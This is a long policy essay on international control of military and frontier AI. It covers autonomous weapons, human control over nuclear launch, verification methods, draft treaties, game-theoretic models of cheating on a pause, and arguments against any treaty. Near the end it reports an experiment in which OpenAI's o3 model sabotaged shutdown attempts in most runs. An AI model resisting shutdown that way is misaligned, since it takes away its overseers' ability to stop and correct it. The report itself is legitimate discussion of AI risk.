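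In a statement to the Geneva talks, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) warned that human control could become "nominal". It cited research showing that people defer more to a machine's suggestions as it becomes more autonomous. Campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful" human control, as Human Rights Watch (2025) has long done. One version of the Geneva draft used different wording and would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operate "without context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch.

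The United States objects to requiring human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US delegation said that human control was a new term, that the law of war does not require it, and that states disagreed on what it meant. The delegation wanted the experts to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures for meeting them. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets commanders decide that a weapon needs no approval for each strike.

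China's position supports the American point about meaning. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China has consistently told the expert group that these weapons must stay under meaningful human control. But in a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable weapons so narrowly that few armies would want one. Among other things, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once it had started. China can therefore support meaningful human control on those terms while giving up almost nothing.

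The United States is right that a phrase each government interprets differently will not settle much. But this is an argument for more precise rules, which it has also opposed negotiating. The ICRC's limits on time, area and number of strikes would be a good place to start, because governments that disagree about what "control" means can still agree that a weapon must shut down after 30 minutes. A similar rule for recommended targets could set a minimum review time or a maximum number of approvals an hour. Officers might still approve every target, but they would have time to notice a mistake.

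### Nuclear launch decisions

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan). The statement was notable because China had previously avoided such a commitment, but it was not a treaty and gave neither country a way to check on the other.

The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information that leads to it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Petrov had no power to launch anything, so a government could replace someone in his position with software and still keep the 2024 promise. The leader would still make the final decision, but might have to make it within a few minutes, based on a high-confidence report from a machine.

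The commander of US nuclear forces said in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large flows of data, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball. Kimball worries that faster processing will leave people less time to oversee both the main decisions and the plans behind them.

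Britain and France have made a broader promise than the United States and China made in their 2024 statement. They say they will keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis. The United States had used similar language in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so the 2024 statement was narrower than its own earlier commitment.

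Countries without nuclear weapons have pushed for more. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution of 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems would not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. The resolution isn't binding. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reported that 115 states supported it in the earlier committee vote, eight opposed it and 44 abstained.

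The United States voted against the resolution even though it says its own nuclear weapons are under human control. It may have been unwilling to let other countries define what that control requires or ask how its command system works. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* attributes the resolution's limits partly to the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

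That divide remained a year later. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the meeting. Perry World House observed in 2026 that governments had found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches weapons by itself, but had not formally committed to renouncing one. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described an understanding that a human should be involved before any major military operation. That understanding covers more than nuclear weapons but is even less precise.

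### Why the ban on blinding lasers held

The best precedent for a rule about intended use is the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995. It covers any laser weapon "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if that is only one of the weapon's functions. Because it sets no technical limits, it did not go out of date as lasers improved. The negotiators also exempted accidental blinding caused by lawful uses of lasers, such as measuring distance or disabling an enemy's sensors.

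No army has openly fielded the blinding lasers that the protocol bans. One explanation is that they were not very useful. A soldier who can see a target well enough to blind it can usually shoot it, and the protocol still allowed dazzlers. CNAS argues that the ban lasted partly because it was so narrow that it hardly affected military effectiveness.

Low military value can't be the whole explanation, because both the United States and China were developing lasers that could damage eyesight in the mid-1990s. The Pentagon cancelled one such weapon in the month the protocol was adopted. Nor can low military value fully explain why more armies don't use gas. CNAS points out that chemical weapons have real military value, since even the threat of gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks that impair their breathing, sight and aim.

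Horror at blinding lasers clearly contributed to the ban, though CNAS admits there is no clear reason to treat a blinding injury as worse than death. A criterion it takes from the legal scholar Sean Watts may help explain the reaction. States find it harder to ban weapons whose wounds ordinary military medicine can treat, and doctors could do little for a burnt retina. The ICRC gives more weight to timing, arguing that full compliance was possible because nobody had yet fielded the weapon.

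All these explanations fit, and we cannot tell from a single case which mattered most. But the availability of substitutes was probably important, because armies gave up little by complying. They would give up more by forgoing autonomous drones. A drone with a human pilot can do much of the same work, but once the enemy jams its radio link, only an autonomous drone can keep searching for a target. This is a large advantage in Ukraine, where both sides jam constantly.

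A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches is more like the laser ban. Most leaders don't want a machine to start a nuclear war, so they give up little by making the promise. The exception is a government that fears a surprise attack will kill its leaders before they can respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders after such an attack, reportedly with a few officers in a bunker still involved. The American public didn't learn of it until 1993.

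### Checking whether a person made the decision

No technology can show whether a person approved a strike in the way that radar can show how far a missile flew in a test. The same drone may have one setting that requires approval and another that does not, and an army can switch between them overnight.

A drone's behaviour in battle is only weak evidence of whether it selected its own target. If soldiers jam its radio link and it still hits a moving truck, they know that no pilot was steering it at the end. But the pilot may have chosen that truck before losing contact and let the drone follow it. The ICRC does not count this as autonomous targeting, so the same hit could be legal or illegal depending on whether the pilot chose the truck.

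Physical features are easier to check. Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating endurance, among other features, because others can observe it and an army cannot easily change it. A limit on endurance could stand in for the ICRC's limits on time and area. A drone that flies at 100 km an hour for at most half an hour cannot go further than 50 km, whatever its software does. But the same rule would also limit drones with human pilots, and negotiators might have to exempt unarmed drones, which an army could arm later.

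Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how unmanned vessels behave near other ships, which would avoid that problem in peacetime. They model these rules on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Armed vessels might have to signal clearly before using force, so that nobody mistook a routine manoeuvre for an attack. The rules would help prevent accidental wars, but they would not show whether a person or a machine had decided to fire.

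States could also agree on how to test weapons. Perry World House argues that commercial AI makes this easier, because companies have already made some of their testing practices public and a treaty could refer to those without exposing a secret programme. A useful test would have to be large, however. If a weapon misidentifies its target with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a mistake is

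(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testers need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon's error rate is below one in 1,000. The ICRC says that states must review a weapon again after any change that affects how it selects or attacks targets. An army that updated its software every week would have to repeat much of this work each time.

Simulations could make the trials cheaper, but no test can include every trick an enemy might try. The rival would also have to believe the results, and the weapon might run different software in war. Testing standards are probably most useful for preventing accidents, since an army has reason to avoid those even if it trusts nobody.

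Another partial remedy is to keep records that investigators can examine later. A weapon could record what its sensors detected, which software version it was running, and who approved the strike and when. To make tampering harder, the army could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each day's records. The fingerprint would not reveal what the records contain, but it would no longer match them if the army later changed even one line.

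A 1996 protocol on mines sets a modest precedent by requiring armies to record where they lay mines and share that information after the fighting ends. Records of strikes would be more sensitive, and an army could leave some out or falsify them when it wrote them. They would also show that someone had pressed a button, but not whether that person had thought about it. They might still be useful to a government investigating its own forces, or after a war in which the losing side had to open its files.

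If nobody can prove a violation quickly, restraint has to depend on fear that the enemy will respond in kind. This has worked without inspectors. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after hearing that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with it. Reciprocity worked because the enemy could see the bayonet and German commanders knew what their soldiers would suffer for carrying it.

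Fear of retaliation deters violations much less reliably when an enemy can't recognise them. An army that wrongly believed the other side had removed human approval might remove its own, and the restraint would collapse even though nobody had violated it first. An army that cheated secretly might go unpunished. Lamberth and Scharre cite Morrow's finding that treaties help states coordinate and that democracies are somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent's violation. But Morrow also concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

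Rules on use look strongest when most states would want to follow them anyway or when violations leave visible physical evidence. A ban on drones that hunt people meets neither condition in a major war. It could still matter in peacetime, because many armies buy their weapons from large companies, which might refuse to develop or advertise illegal ones.

### Political declarations and who signed them

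Governments have found it easier to agree on principles than on bans. The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Under the declaration, states should conduct legal reviews of weapons, test them, train the people who use them and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration bans nothing and has no legal force. The November revision dropped the February text's provision on human control of nuclear decisions.

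The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support from the leading military powers fell as the series went on.

| Document | Who joined | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries, including the United States and China | Russia, which was not invited, and Israel |
| Political Declaration, revised in November 2023 | More than 50 countries by late 2024, including the United States and Britain | China, Russia and India |
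| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries, including the United States | China |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | The United States and China |

China joined only the first and vaguest of the four. The Seoul blueprint, which China declined to endorse, called for human involvement both in nuclear decisions and in the actions that inform them. Two months later, China agreed to the narrower wording with Biden. The difference may have mattered to Beijing, though China has not said so.

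The United States changed its position more sharply. In 2024 it supported the UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, which affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. A year later it voted with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against a similar resolution, which an Assembly committee approved by 166 votes to five. According to Klare, the United States said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over an important technology. The resolution mainly urged states to study the risks and arranged three days of talks.

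These documents can still influence countries that have not decided how to use military AI, and allies that sign them may find it easier to adopt common tests. Lamberth and Scharre think such statements can shape other states' views but cannot constrain those states. If the United States won't endorse voluntary principles it helped write, though, it is unlikely to accept similar ones as law in the near future.

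### Why European AI laws leave out defence

European governments have passed binding rules on particular uses of AI, but only civilian ones. The EU AI Act has a compute threshold for general-purpose models, but most of it concerns uses. It bans some, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and regulates others, such as choosing whom to hire. Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same system to armies and banks must still follow the Act, as must anyone who moves a military system into civilian use.

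The exemption exists partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state and generally require all of them to agree on defence policy. The Act's preamble also states that international law is a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. This leaves the matter to negotiations such as those in Geneva, where Russia or the United States can block a binding rule.

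The Council of Europe had even less choice about defence, because its 1949 founding statute puts national defence outside its scope. Its AI convention therefore excludes defence. The separate exemption for national security was a political decision. Both exemptions made the laws easier to pass, since governments that would accept rules on hiring software might have rejected the whole text if it had covered their armies or intelligence agencies.

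Where rules on AI uses leave out defence, the companies that supply military AI sometimes try to set limits themselves. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes a dispute in which Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". OpenAI then reached an agreement that referred to the human control required by existing policy, but a government can usually rewrite policy more easily than a treaty. A company's terms also cover only its own products, so an army that dislikes the terms can buy from a competitor or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

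## Full treaty proposals and what happens if someone cheats

Rules on particular uses would leave frontier AI largely unrestricted, and controls on chips, training or research are each weak without the others, so the most complete treaty designs combine them. A treaty also has to specify who makes decisions and what happens when a member breaks the rules, and these turn out to be the harder questions.

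### The draft by Scher and colleagues

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has 15 articles and is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last for decades. They accept that it would sacrifice useful AI, hurt financial markets and end America's lead, but they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the halt.

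The treaty would start with the United States and China because neither can stop the race alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years, so nearly every other country would eventually have to join.

An Executive Council would run the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would track chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible way to keep the rules up to date, and the INF Treaty had no mechanism as quick.

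Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they were, in private hands, but the owner of a small cluster might have to send the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Anyone training on the largest cluster allowed outside the monitored sites could do only modest runs. At their fastest useful setting, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. Inspectors might struggle to find illegal clusters of under 100 chips.

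Between those two levels, a developer would show officials its code and data before starting, and an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. Each country could therefore block a legal training run in the other, either because the run worried it or because it was annoyed about something else. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, officials could still make exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

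Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could order an inspection at 24 hours' notice. If it found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks on a forbidden project to air strikes on its data centre.

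These penalties look much stronger against small countries than against the two that matter most, the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it, though no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to rely on their own intelligence services as well, and Protective Actions need no advance approval. In a serious dispute between the two, the draft ultimately depends on spying and the threat of force.

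A country would have to give 12 months' notice to leave the treaty, twice as long as under the INF Treaty. During that time it would have to give up or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for such a condition, and a government determined enough to leave would probably ignore it.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed a different kind of deal in July 2026. The plan, written by six people including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, aims to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a detailed story in which superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

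In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. AI then improves more slowly until 2035, when it matches the best human experts. Development stops for the next five years while researchers, helped by huge numbers of these AI systems, work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Scher and colleagues would stop development well before AI reaches expert level, because they doubt that anyone could trust such systems to do the safety research.

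The two plans also take opposite approaches to publishing research. Scher and colleagues would ban the publication of methods that make AI much more capable. Plan A would require companies to publish almost everything about how they train their models, along with a live public record of what their research clusters are doing, though work for customers would stay private. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo argued that this would be safer than relying on government auditors. A company could fool auditors by waiting until a monthly audit was over or passing off dangerous work as harmless research, but would find it harder to fool every rival and foreign government watching the record.

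Publishing everything also gives each discovery to anyone with a hidden data centre. Kokotajlo answers that a secret project would have too few chips to make much use of it. Plan A estimates that governments could track 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and move them to licensed sites, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains. It also considers a case in which China builds a secret AI project beneath a hydroelectric power station, and puts the project's chance of success below 10 per cent.

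Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's giant data centres to do so within months. This is a good reason to fear the present race, but it doesn't show that the deal would hold. The missing 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million frontier chips would be about 300,000. If one government had them all and each were as fast as an H100, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days.

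A reader on the AI Futures Project's site also objected that China might sign and cheat even if its secret project was likely to fail, because the deal would still slow the United States. That would be true only if China gained more from America's delay than it lost from its own, which a country that was behind might well believe.

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies while the other monitors it. This avoids a powerful world regulator, but someone still has to decide whether a strange reading is an accounting error or a violation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that the plan explains how the two sides would see each other's work and destroy each other's chips, but not how they would make decisions. The draft by Scher and colleagues handles decision-making much better, though it relies on a pair of vetoes.

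The plan's authors think something like it has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would still be roughly 15 per cent if it did.

### An atomic agency for AI

A more familiar proposal is an AI version of the IAEA, which OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 for projects above some level of capability or computing power. Such an agency would inspect AI development without necessarily stopping it. The IAEA already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities, so constant monitoring of industrial sites is possible.

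The nuclear system works partly because countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons, and let inspectors check, can expect help with nuclear power and medicine. An AI agency could offer its members chips, computing time, the use of powerful models and help with safety. Scher and colleagues would let members keep running AI and buy new chips, while sellers would normally refuse non-members. Their proposal is much stricter about chipmaking equipment, because a country might join, build a chip factory and then leave.

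Computing time is probably the best thing to offer. A country could use it for hospitals or businesses, and the agency could cut it off if the country broke the rules. Access to models is worth less, because a free model nearly as good tends to appear within months. Countries with no AI industry might still find the package attractive, since running a free model for millions of people takes a lot of chips.

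It is harder to see what an agency could offer the United States or China. Both already have powerful models and large data centres, and China has been slow to let in even the American chips it is allowed to buy. Each country mainly wants restraint from the other, which an agency can help verify but cannot provide.

The IAEA also carries out most of its inspections in countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty admit inspectors only to civilian sites they choose. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would therefore inspect almost every country except the two with the most advanced models.

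An AI agency would have to detect violations faster than the IAEA, which aims to notice missing plutonium within about a month. That would be too slow for a large data centre. The IAEA's 35-member board can report a violator to the UN Security Council without the violator's consent, but the United States and China can both veto action there.

### Why a pause becomes harder to enforce

During a pause in training, companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers. A government that secretly restarted development after two years would therefore have far more computing power than when it signed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) mathematically models how this growth in computing power affects an agreement.

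Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first the follower makes 81 per cent of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader stops and the follower keeps going, the follower has fewer and fewer of those ideas left to pick up, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. The leader therefore has a response window of 12 months to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

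In the model, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. After a two-year pause in which no one cheats, the follower is as far behind as before, but it could now catch up in 5.74 months.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating a bad bet. An agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that succeeds 3.2. A cheat caught in time ends up in the open race. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth

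3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p*

This equals 2.5 when *p* is about 32 per cent, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would miss two attempts in three. If monitors turn up proof of cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of doing so within a window of *w* months is

1 − e^(−*mw*)

As the window shrinks, *m* has to rise. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, its gain from choosing the agreement over the race.

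| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The monitoring cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until month 31.8. Anyone who started cheating then could not catch up before a 36-month pause ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement could begin. If the leader took two months to respond by restarting, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

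These dates depend on assumed inputs, so they are not forecasts. Gan chose the values of 2.5, 1.0 and 3.2 and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgement. The model also counts overtaking the leader temporarily as valuable in itself. With Gan's numbers, a leader that waited for the scheduled end of the pause would still reach the final level of AI first, so the follower would have little reason to cheat if only finishing first mattered.

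Some of the omissions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that monitoring costs only money, whereas Coe and Vaynman's main point was that inspections also expose military secrets. A 32 per cent chance of detection may deter a calculating government, but one that cheated anyway would still go undetected about two times in three. Anyone who thinks a single undetected violation could end in human extinction would want a far higher chance of detection.

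Gan's mechanism is more convincing than the dates. In the equations, the window shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so a treaty limiting the number of chips could slow or stop the shrinking. Scher and colleagues' council could cap how many AI chips factories make each year. Plan A would let chip numbers grow but would have each side destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. It needs such a provision because its planned pause is more than three times as long as 18.9 months.

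Gan also finds that an agreement lasts longer if it makes both countries safer. If inspectors verified that the follower did as much safety research as the leader, both countries would gain more from the deal, and it could hold until month 25.5.

### Sanctions, a new race or sabotage

Sanctions are usually the first response to a broken agreement. They could hurt a country that has to import its chips, but they did not stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept building more despite years of UN sanctions. Sanctions on the United States or China would be harder to organise and would hurt all their trading partners. Sanctions also work slowly, while a forbidden training run might take a month.

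The other side could instead resume its own development, which would remove the cheat's advantage without needing a court or council. Gan's model depends on this threat. But carrying it out would restart the race that both governments signed the treaty to avoid. If a government believes that a race would probably end in disaster, its rival may doubt that it would restart one.

Gan's main example assumes fairly mild risks. When he used the AI Futures Project's much grimmer estimates, which imply an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader in his model preferred not to respond to cheating. Its threat to respond became believable only after 6.1 months of safety research had made racing less dangerous. Monitoring became too expensive at month 10.4, so the agreement could work for only about four months.

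A 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on sabotage and needs no treaty. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. If any country made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would wreck the project, first with secret cyberattacks and perhaps later with missiles. Supporters argue that countries would not attempt such a bid because data centres are easy to damage.

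The main objection is that this could start a war. A bid to dominate AI is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack, because it may look like an ordinary company training its next model. Each government would have to guess when its rival had gone too far, and a wrong guess might mean bombing a nuclear power over a commercial product. The threat would also encourage governments to hide or bury their data centres, which would make any later treaty harder to verify.

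Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. To make such attacks less likely to escalate, their treaty would require the attacker to announce what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members to promise not to retaliate. A small country might keep that promise, if only because it had no choice, but it is hard to believe that the United States or China would.

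Plan A describes two ways to destroy data centres without killing anyone. In the first, each country would control expiring licences on the other's new chips. The second is cruder but harder to hack. The United States would build its new data centres somewhere like Mongolia, and China would build its own somewhere like Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips before soldiers arrived.

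Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the destruction should be damaging enough to be a last resort, but not so damaging that it leads to a world war, though he admits that it still might. The damage would also grow over time. In Plan A's scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, because AI does most of the work. An American president who shut down China's new data centres would have to expect China to do the same in return, and so might prefer to tolerate a good deal of cheating.

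### The case against any treaty

All these designs assume that a treaty would be worth having if someone could enforce it. Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, reject that assumption. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and nothing an inspector could see would have changed. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section in which this argument appears.)

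Their strongest argument is that a treaty with the same rules for the United States and China would constrain the United States more. American courts would enforce it against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party could quietly exempt its own. Employees and journalists would also be more likely to expose cheating in the United States. And since China is behind in chips and frontier models, any delay would give it time to catch up. They conclude that Beijing supports global rules on AI as a way to slow the United States down.

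They also warn that sharing technology in exchange for inspections can backfire. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, which led to the IAEA and spread civilian nuclear technology around the world. Some of that technology ended up in weapons programmes. In the best-known case, India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

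Dodge and Hochberg also don't think detection would be enough. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the wars, but they lacked the will to stop it. The history of the INF Treaty supports their view, since years of American accusations did not make Russia give up its missile.

They would prefer the United States to deny China and its allies everything needed for advanced AI, including chips, chipmaking tools, cloud services and skilled people, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

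The argument about unequal enforcement is hard to answer. Supporters of a treaty can say their designs assume both sides will cheat, but much of the equipment meant to catch them does not yet exist. The claim that nobody can inspect AI is weaker. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet their own policy would require governments to track chips around the world, including those already sold. They could reply that an embargo can tolerate more leaks than a treaty, but that is an argument about how good the monitoring has to be, not whether it is possible.

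Their alternative also has a time limit. They cite estimates that Western control of key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. China might then have its own supply of advanced chips, no agreement with the United States and a strong memory of the embargo.

The recommendation to go as fast as possible is also hard to reconcile with their own evidence. They describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged attempts to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and take this as a sign that AI is developing "a mind of its own". If that is right, building a more powerful system before China does would not ensure that the United States could control it.

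The White House shares much of their outlook, though its tone has softened. In early November 2026, President Trump said he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would be among the strongest forms of regulation.

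### Calls to slow down without a treaty

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not say when anyone should use those tools. The request is modest, but it addresses a gap, because neither Scher and colleagues' treaty nor Plan A would work without better monitoring.

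Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September and called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In November he set out the law he wanted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, allow outside tests and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the big companies would be writing rules to suit themselves.

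An American law of this kind would not need China's consent or its inspectors, and Congress could change it much more easily than a treaty. But it would not bind Chinese companies, and a single 90-day wait could use up most of the three-month American lead over the best Chinese open-weight models.

Kokotajlo thinks the danger is smaller than it looks, because Chinese laboratories learn so much from American ones, by copying their ideas, training on their models' answers and probably spying, that slowing the Americans would slow the Chinese too. He would require frontier companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training. He guesses they now use about half for research and training. He thinks the rule might slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent and would be fairly easy to check.

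Gan's model partly supports him, because the follower in it also gets most of its progress from the leader and needs a year to close a six-month gap. But Gan derived that share of progress from assumptions rather than measuring it. If Chinese laboratories are better at their own research than Gan assumed, a United States that slowed down would lose its lead sooner.

Kokotajlo now wishes that Plan A had started with domestic regulation. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first, see what China does, and seek a verified deal if China races ahead. Many Americans already want strict AI rules whatever other countries do, and domestic rules would give the government practice at inspecting data centres before it had to inspect anyone else's.
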